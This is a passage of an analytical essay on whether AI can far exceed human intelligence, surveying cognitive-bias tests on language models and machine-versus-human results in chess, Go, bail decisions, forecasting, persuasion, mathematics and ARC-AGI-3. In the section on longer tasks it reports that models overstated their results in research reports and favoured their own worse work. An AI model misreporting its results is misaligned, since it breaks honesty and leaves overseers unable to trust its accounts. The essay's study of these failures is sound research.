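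Premise 3 looks correct for these errors, and the drawbacks are small. The 2011 forecast was wrong about the method but partly right about the result, since networks that learned from human text now follow some rules of probability much better than people do. But this skill can be fragile. When Jhang hid the numbers in a story, Qwen3-8B's answers were off by about 30 points on average and the older GPT-4o mini's by 11, though each figure is based on only four problems.

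A model can also follow one rule of reasoning but break another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made no conjunction errors on 50 English items. But when they were tested on whether their estimates moved consistently in one direction as a cause became stronger, about 30% of the comparisons went the wrong way.

### Familiar questions and new ones

A model may get the Linda problem right because its training text contains the problem and its answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the well-known errors on the classic tests, but we would expect the same result if they had learned the tests.

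Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested this on Jev, a specialised model that makes quick choices for other software to act on. They first gave it a well-known problem of the Linda type, in which it had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose the right answer in all 500 runs. When they changed the details but kept the structure, Jev chose the wrong answer in all 500 runs, with a reported confidence of about 95%.

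On 30 further problems, Jev was wrong 54% of the time. It always got 11 of them right and always got nine wrong. On two problems, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Someone who applied the conjunction rule would not behave like this.

| Who answered | Questions | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|---|
| 553 people | Election forecasts | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | The same forecasts | 18.8% |
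| Mistral Large | 50 items in *OptimismBench* | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The same 50 items | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini Flash 3 | The same 50 items | 0% |
| Jev | Well-known Linda-type problem | 0% |
| Jev | Edited version | 100% |
| Jev | 30 new problems | 54% |

Nobody gave the 30 new problems to a human group, so Jev's results on them don't show that it is more biased than people. Its error rate was lower than the 85% that Tversky and Kahneman found among students on the Linda problem. Jev's makers also designed it for speed, so it is a poor guide to how the strongest models reason when they have time to work through a problem.

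Familiarity with the problems cannot explain all the good scores. Jev also answered three adapted cognitive reflection questions correctly in all 1,500 runs. Jhang's conjunction problems used newly written characters, such as Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and keeps a list of every bird he has seen. GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2%. For characters like this, Sonnet 5.5 and one version of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the combination a lower average rating than its less likely part, which is consistent with the conjunction rule.

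Like people, the current models still did slightly better when the related statements appeared together. They rated the combination 2 to 3 points higher than its less likely part when Jhang asked about each statement in a separate conversation.

Familiarity with a puzzle can even cause a model to make an error. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version of the Linda problem that gives away the answer by stating that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asking whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist. The paper uses the reply from o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an example of "reasoning delirium", one of the ways a familiar puzzle can corrupt a model's answer to an easier one.

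### Anchoring, framing and longer thinking

Anchoring has been harder to get rid of. Jhang showed models a number that was 50% too high or a third too low, told them that a random-number generator had produced it, and then asked a factual question. He did this for 50 questions. On his scale, 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the two numbers. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a larger model, scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 also scored low.

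Part of this improvement came from knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already recall many of the answers, so they didn't need to estimate them from an anchor. The way they estimate unfamiliar quantities may not have improved.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, avoided this difficulty by using management decisions, which have no answer for a model to remember. He gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 items from a collection of such decisions, five for each of six biases. In a typical anchoring item, a manager decides how much of a budget to allocate, and one version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Kraishan measured how far the biasing words moved the average answer, as a share of the whole scale. A positive number means the models' answers moved in the same direction as people's.

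| Bias | Average movement | Consistent across items? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | No |
| Favouring evidence for one's own view | −0.14 | No |
| Persisting with a failing course of action | −0.07 | No |
| Availability | −0.04 | No |

All seven models showed anchoring, with answers moving by about one and a half points on average on an 11-point scale. Framing also affected all seven, but in the opposite direction to people. A model that overcorrects in this way still gives different answers to equivalent questions, so it is no more consistent than a person who makes the usual mistake. Loss aversion was also reversed, but this is less clearly a bias because, as Kraishan notes, a reasoner who maximised the average payoff would produce the same result. By that standard, the models' answers would be correct and the human ones mistakes.

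How biased Jev appears depends heavily on how researchers measure the bias. When outcomes were presented as losses instead of gains, the share of runs in which it chose the safe option fell only from 100% to 97%, compared with a fall from 72% to 22% among people in the original experiment. But the probability it assigned to the risky option rose by 34 percentage points. An anchor also had less effect on Jev than on people. Jev suggested a sentence of 6.2 months for a shoplifting case after reading that two dice had totaled 3, and 6.6 months for the same case after reading that they had totaled 9. In a 2006 experiment, legal professionals suggested 5.3 months after a total of 3 and 7.8 months after a total of 9.

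Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If anchoring comes from stopping too early, as in Lieder's model of human estimates, longer reasoning should reduce it, but Kraishan found no sign of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed as much bias when it wrote several hundred words of reasoning as when it wrote none, and the other models did not reliably improve. This evidence covers only moderate amounts of reasoning, and three of the seven models ignored his limits or reasoned for about the same length whatever he asked.

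Other researchers disagree about whether reasoning helps. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models negotiate prices and found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* tested models on clinical cases, where anchoring means holding on to a first impression of the patient. The reasoning models GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 anchored most often, in 26.4% and 23.6% of cases. DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through trial and reward, anchored in only 6.9%, compared with 22.2% for another model built on the same base. The type of training may matter more than the amount of reasoning.

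Simple changes to the prompt have had small or mixed effects. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell by about a tenth, but the test had only five items, so the drop could be chance. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, which cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring score from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. Bini and colleagues got modestly more rational answers by telling the models to think like an investor who follows expected utility.

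Biases therefore seem to shrink with ability mainly on questions that a definite rule can answer, such as those about conjunctions and base rates. Models that are good at such questions can still be swayed by an irrelevant number or a change of wording. Stanovich and West found a similar pattern in people. Large surveys show that biases remain common in models. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models and found responses consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

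### Where the biases come from

Models could have picked up biases from the human text used in pretraining or from later fine-tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found biases in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but left open whether the biases were there before fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instructions and on the other's, then measuring 32 biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining.

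Fine-tuning still had large effects on particular biases. One of the 32 biases was the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. On valid arguments, T5's score for this bias went from about zero to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's went from about zero to −0.32, which is the opposite of the human tendency.

The swap suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining, but not necessarily from human errors in the text. The two networks also differ in design, which could affect their biases. Both are very small by 2026 standards, and developers now use far more fine-tuning than when these models came out.

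Some machine errors do not look like copies of human ones. People who often made conjunction errors about the election were no more likely than others to make the matching error with "or", rating "A or B" as less probable than A. In GPT-5, however, the two error rates had a correlation of 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign of a single cause, though they warn that errors this rare are hard to interpret. Models that learned from people may also have biases of their own, as readers of Sotala's 2009 post had expected of early AI systems.

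### Judgement on longer tasks

Laboratory questions take seconds to answer, but the early writers on AI risk were interested in tasks such as science and engineering. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

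Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer models tested in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on the paper's tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

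*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, describes another failure of judgement. Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

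A psychologist might call these failures anchoring, favouring one's own side and overconfidence, but their resemblance to human biases may be superficial. A model might rely on its first attempt because it cannot produce a second, or overstate a result because human raters rewarded confident reports during training. But a model that prefers worse work because the work is its own departs systematically from a clear standard, so the preference is a bias whatever causes it.

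### Biases and ability

These failures occurred in models that are far better than most people at some very hard tasks. A few months before Epoch's tests, someone using Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Qwen3-8B is far from the best possible thinker, yet it nearly matched Bayes' rule on problems of a kind that most physicians get wrong. Counting biases is therefore a poor way to measure how far a person or an AI is from the upper limit of intelligence.

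Someone who accepts the argument from biases can reply that the machines would do even better without their biases, which is probably true. A model that could recognise better work would often produce a better report, and one that checked its first attempt would catch some of its mistakes. On this reading, biases in a very capable machine are evidence that intelligence could exceed the machine's level as well as the human level.

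But the room for improvement depends on how much harm each bias does. Jev's anchoring moved a sentence by about nine days, whereas overstating the results of a failed experiment could send a research team in the wrong direction for months. Researchers could measure such harm directly by letting a model choose between its own draft and a better human one, having an independent judge make the same choice, and comparing the quality of the drafts selected.

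## How far above people machines have gone, task by task

Premise 4 of the argument from biases is that avoiding human errors would bring large gains on many tasks that matter. Machine scores test this more directly than a count of biases does. If a program beats the best people at a task, the room for improvement above the human level is at least as large as the program's lead. But the lead alone does not show why the program did better, since most programs have more data or computing power for the task than any person does. If people improve after studying the machine, part of the difference was in their methods.

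### Chess and Go

Chess ratings predict results by a simple formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. The strongest programs are rated roughly 3600 on lists of computer players. The two scales come from separate groups of players, so the difference is only approximate, but a program with a 700-point lead would be expected to score 98%, counting a draw as half a win.

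Researchers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces. How well the whole game can be played is unknown, but the top programs draw with each other so often that organisers start their games from positions that favour one side. Better play may therefore improve their results only slightly.

Much of the machines' early lead in chess came from search. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. Programmers then found better methods. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed but still thousands of times faster than a person.

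In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one in 2016. DeepMind gave that version an Elo rating of 3,739 and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, a rating of 5,185. Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero was rated only 3,055, so search added about 2,100 points. Even without search, its play depended on millions of practice games, far more than a person could play in a lifetime.

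Professional Go players have learned from Go programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used one such program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. The players had the same brains and the same view of the board as before, so their earlier play must have been limited partly by how they chose moves. Even after improving, they are still far weaker than the programs.

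The programs have also surpassed people while still making systematic errors. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. He slowly encircled a group of its stones while drawing its play elsewhere on the board. Researchers had found this tactic by training another program to look for weaknesses. Most decent human players would have noticed the danger.

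### Simple formulas and expert judgement

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well experts and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success at college or return to prison. The formulas usually used the same kind of records as the experts, and generally did as well or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies.

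Formulas that outperform experts are probably the closest match to what the early writers on AI risk had in mind, because the formulas needed less computation than the experts. However, people who fit formulas usually have records of how past cases turned out, while an expert may never learn most of those outcomes. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg removed that advantage by fitting equations to clinical psychologists' own diagnoses, without using the correct answers. The equations were usually more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because they treated similar patients the same way every time. The improvement therefore came from removing inconsistency, which is a real design fault but not a cognitive bias.

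A more consequential example is deciding which defendants to release before trial. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on records from New York City, where the law told judges to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. They estimated in 2018 that the program could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have returned to court, so the researchers inferred this by comparing strict and lenient judges.

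A recognisable bias explains some of this gap. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that the judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they were too lenient towards high-risk defendants accused of something minor and too harsh on low-risk defendants accused of something serious. Inconsistency also mattered, since a program trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. The bail study is therefore good evidence that better judgement can bring a large gain, although the program also learned from far more cases than one judge sees.

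Predicting how people's lives will turn out has been much harder. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, using nearly 13,000 facts about each of about 4,200 families. The best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression that used four facts: three about the mother, and the outcome itself or something close to it, measured six years earlier.

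Complex methods had little chance to show an advantage with so few families and so many clues, for the same reason that take-the-best can match regression on small samples. The contest did not include predictions by teachers or social workers, so its results can't be compared with human performance. But it shows that machine learning can leave most of the prediction error even with a great deal of data.

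### Forecasting world events

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that machines will far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. They attributed machines' superiority at chess to speed, which they thought was irrelevant in most other areas. In many areas they expected a high irreducible error, with human performance "essentially near that limit". For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, said both predictions were already false or soon would be.

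Forecasters are often graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best AI model scored 0.101.

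*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test, ForecastBench. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters for the first time on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the spring, the best AI's Brier score on these questions had still been about 50% worse than theirs, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

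Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, and the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams. AI systems may also copy the market prices available to them, and one model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. The human sample was also small. *The copier line* counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters.

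Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving new questions to its best forecasters (Pros) and to AI programs (bots). The table shows how a team of the best bots scored against a team of Pros. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
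| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) explains in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference could easily be chance. Four of the ten Pros still scored higher than every individual bot. In a separate Metaculus tournament open to the public, AI programs held five of the top ten places in August. Robert de Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, cited that result in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) to explain why he had changed his mind. He has been working with an AI forecasting company.

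The prediction about forecasting has held so far, since machines have caught up with trained people but not clearly passed them. If people were near the limit, we would expect bots to improve quickly and then stop at about the human level. The last two seasons fit that pattern, but they also fit a brief pause before the bots pull ahead.

Other evidence suggests that forecasts can be more accurate than a single person's. Teams could not consistently beat individuals if individuals were already making the best possible forecasts. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. In September 2025 they were certain of an interest rate cut, while the market put the chance at a little over 90%. One correct forecast proves little, but a long record of beating the market would mean that forecasts can be more accurate than the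 market price, which combines many people's judgements.

Debiasing has probably helped forecasting bots somewhat. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, describes a formula that corrects for overconfidence and similar faults. If events that a bot rates 90% likely happen only 80% of the time, the formula lowers its future forecasts to match. This improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, about as much as the best models on ForecastBench were improving each year. Among the prizewinning bots in one tournament, 40% of the top 15 explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7% of the bottom half.

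The choice of underlying model mattered most, and searching for news was essential. In one live test, removing a system's search tool made its Brier score 3.6 times as high. Most of the winners also combined several forecasts. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than others, so telling a model to follow Bayes' rule, which people neglect, did not remove the need for better information.

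### Persuasion

Research up to 2025 found AI and people about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that language models can match people, though this depends heavily on how the models are used. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes two of the larger experiments from 2025. In one, with 900 participants, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent. The other, which tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, found that training and prompting a model to persuade mattered more than giving it personal information.

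*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with skilled people. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much further each group moved people's ratings than a non-political chat did.

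| Persuader | Movement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 14 |

The coaching was meant to teach the debaters the AI's methods. For eight hours, they could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said instead. Unlike the Go players, they gained little from studying the machine. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

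Another experiment shows that the AI was more persuasive because it wrote more and faster. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across people and machines, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

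Nearly all of the machine's lead over the best debaters therefore came from speed. That is more like a computing gap than a design gap, and it is evidence against the view that speed matters in few areas outside games such as chess. Listeners' biases may still have contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a case's strength, though their data cannot distinguish this from other explanations.

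The study does not test the exact prediction about persuasion. In its last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. It is still unknown whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at making people harm themselves. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

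### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Machines have made their most dramatic recent gains in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a full year was four. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

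An older estimate, from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, puts the half-life of notable conjectures at about 100 years, meaning that mathematicians resolve half of them in a century. At that rate, they would resolve only about one in 300 in six months. The recent pace is about 90 times as fast, though the comparison is rough because the lists of conjectures were different.

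Machines are still a long way from the ceiling. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The release leaves out more than 90% of the 4,000. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

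These results are difficult to connect with any bias that psychologists have catalogued. Neglect of base rates, for example, does not explain why mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A language model has read much of the published literature, and a company can run it on thousands of problems at once and check many of its proofs by computer. Part of the lead may also come from better ideas. One of OpenAI's papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis with a new technique that made two existing methods compatible. Someone with the same knowledge might have found that technique with enough time, so nobody can say how much of the lead comes from design and how much from computing power.

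ARC-AGI-3 reduces the advantage AI models get from having read so much. It consists of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, so part of the improvement came from letting the model keep that reasoning. For a fair comparison with older models, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recommends using GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7%, against 7.8% for the earlier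 GPT-5.6 Sol.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means completing every level about as efficiently as a typical person who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public. At least two people beat each game, but on the 25 public games, people succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra completed levels with 51.7% fewer actions on average than the median successful player. It therefore needed less experience of each game than people did, which is unusual for a machine.

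The computing for a full set of games cost about $17,000 to $50,000, while people received about $13 per game they attempted. The model also wrote itself notes in a compact code that recorded where objects were and what each action did. The people had no scratch pad, and some might have done much better with pencil and paper.

### What the machines did differently

The table lists the measured gaps. The last column gives the most likely main source of each machine's lead, though identifying that source is often a matter of judgement.

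| Task | People | Machines | Known ceiling | Main source of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2882 at best | About 3,600 | Perfect play with up to seven pieces | Search and better programs |
| Go | Lost 4–1 in 2016 | Later version rated 1,446 points above the 2016 winner | Unknown | Search and practice games |
| Expert predictions | Varies | About 10% more accurate | Unknown | Consistency and records of outcomes |
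| Bail decisions | New York judges | Up to 25% fewer missed court dates | Unknown | Records of outcomes, consistency, less weight on the current charge |
| Forecasting | Team of Pros | 0.26 points behind | Unknown | No lead |
| Persuasion by text | 9.7 points | About 14 points | Unknown | Speed |
| Leading open problems in mathematics | At most four in a year | 32 in six months | Whatever can be proved | Knowledge and search |
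| ARC-AGI-3 | Median successful player | 51.7% fewer actions | Shortest solution | Computing and written notes |

Of these tasks, only bail decisions offer good evidence that removing a particular human bias contributed to a machine's lead. In forecasting, correcting for overconfidence helped machines catch up with people. The largest leads are in games and mathematics, where a machine can try many possibilities and check which ones work, and a person who avoided every bias psychologists have identified would still lose to a chess program.

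The design gap may still be large. The improvement in professional Go shows that experts can miss better methods for decades, and nobody noticed how much better the players could be until they saw how a machine played. But the players' mistakes did not match any bias that psychologists had named.

### Limits set by the world

Chaos limits prediction in a way that better reasoning cannot overcome. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows until the system behaves completely differently. Edward Lorenz noticed this in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather from numbers rounded to three decimal places instead of six. The simulated weather soon looked nothing like the original run.

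Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast will then last about ten days. Instruments 1,000 times as precise would make it last 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more. In the real atmosphere, more precision would help less than this, because very small disturbances grow even faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

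For weather more than two weeks ahead, even a far more intelligent forecaster could do little more than give the odds for the season. Machines can still do better within that limit. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about 40 years of weather records, beat the leading conventional system on 90% of measures in forecasts of up to ten days. Politics may have similar limits, since a war can depend on one person's decision or an assassin's aim, but nobody has measured them.

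Limits on prediction do not always limit success. A driver cannot know which gusts of wind will hit the car in an hour, but can correct the steering when they come. A machine that reacted faster or prepared for more possibilities could achieve more than a person without predicting any further ahead.

Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no computer program can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. OpenAI's October release includes a proof of the corresponding result for fractions. A machine can still solve many of these equations, but being fast and free of bias won't give it a method that works for every one.

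### Hall's case for a low ceiling

J. Storrs Hall, in the Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy*, argued that useful intelligence will not go far above the human level. He reasoned that each person's way of thinking makes some insights easier and others harder, so a varied group can discover things that none of its members could alone. Hall asked whether the resources for two brains would do more as one big brain or as two small ones. He noted that intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, birds and primates, and that evolution usually led to many small brains. For problems beyond any one person, he expected well-organised groups of human-level minds to do about as well as a single superior one. He accepted that machines might run faster, but thought people could eventually speed up too by moving to faster hardware.

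Forecasting gives his view some support. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots matched the Pros, though four of the Pros still beat every individual bot. But team size alone was not enough, since a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, scoring 12 points below the Pros.

The persuasion results also fit, since the AI was no more persuasive than coached debaters when it had to write at their speed. But an AI that was faster at everything could accomplish far more than people, even if none of its individual thoughts were better. People cannot yet move to faster hardware, so by allowing for greater speed, Hall concedes much of the claim that machines could go far above the human level in practice.

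Chess is hard to reconcile with his view. In 1999, Kasparov played an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves with advice from several strong young players, and Kasparov won. The best programs are now about 700 rating points above the best person, and adding more human players would not make up that difference.

Mathematicians have worked much as Hall recommends for centuries, with thousands of specialists who publish, compete and build on one another's work. Before the recent wave of AI results, they never resolved more than four of the 100 leading problems in a year. OpenAI's models had earlier worked on problems in groups of up to 10,000, which would have fit Hall's theory, but the typical result in the October release used too little computing for a group that large.
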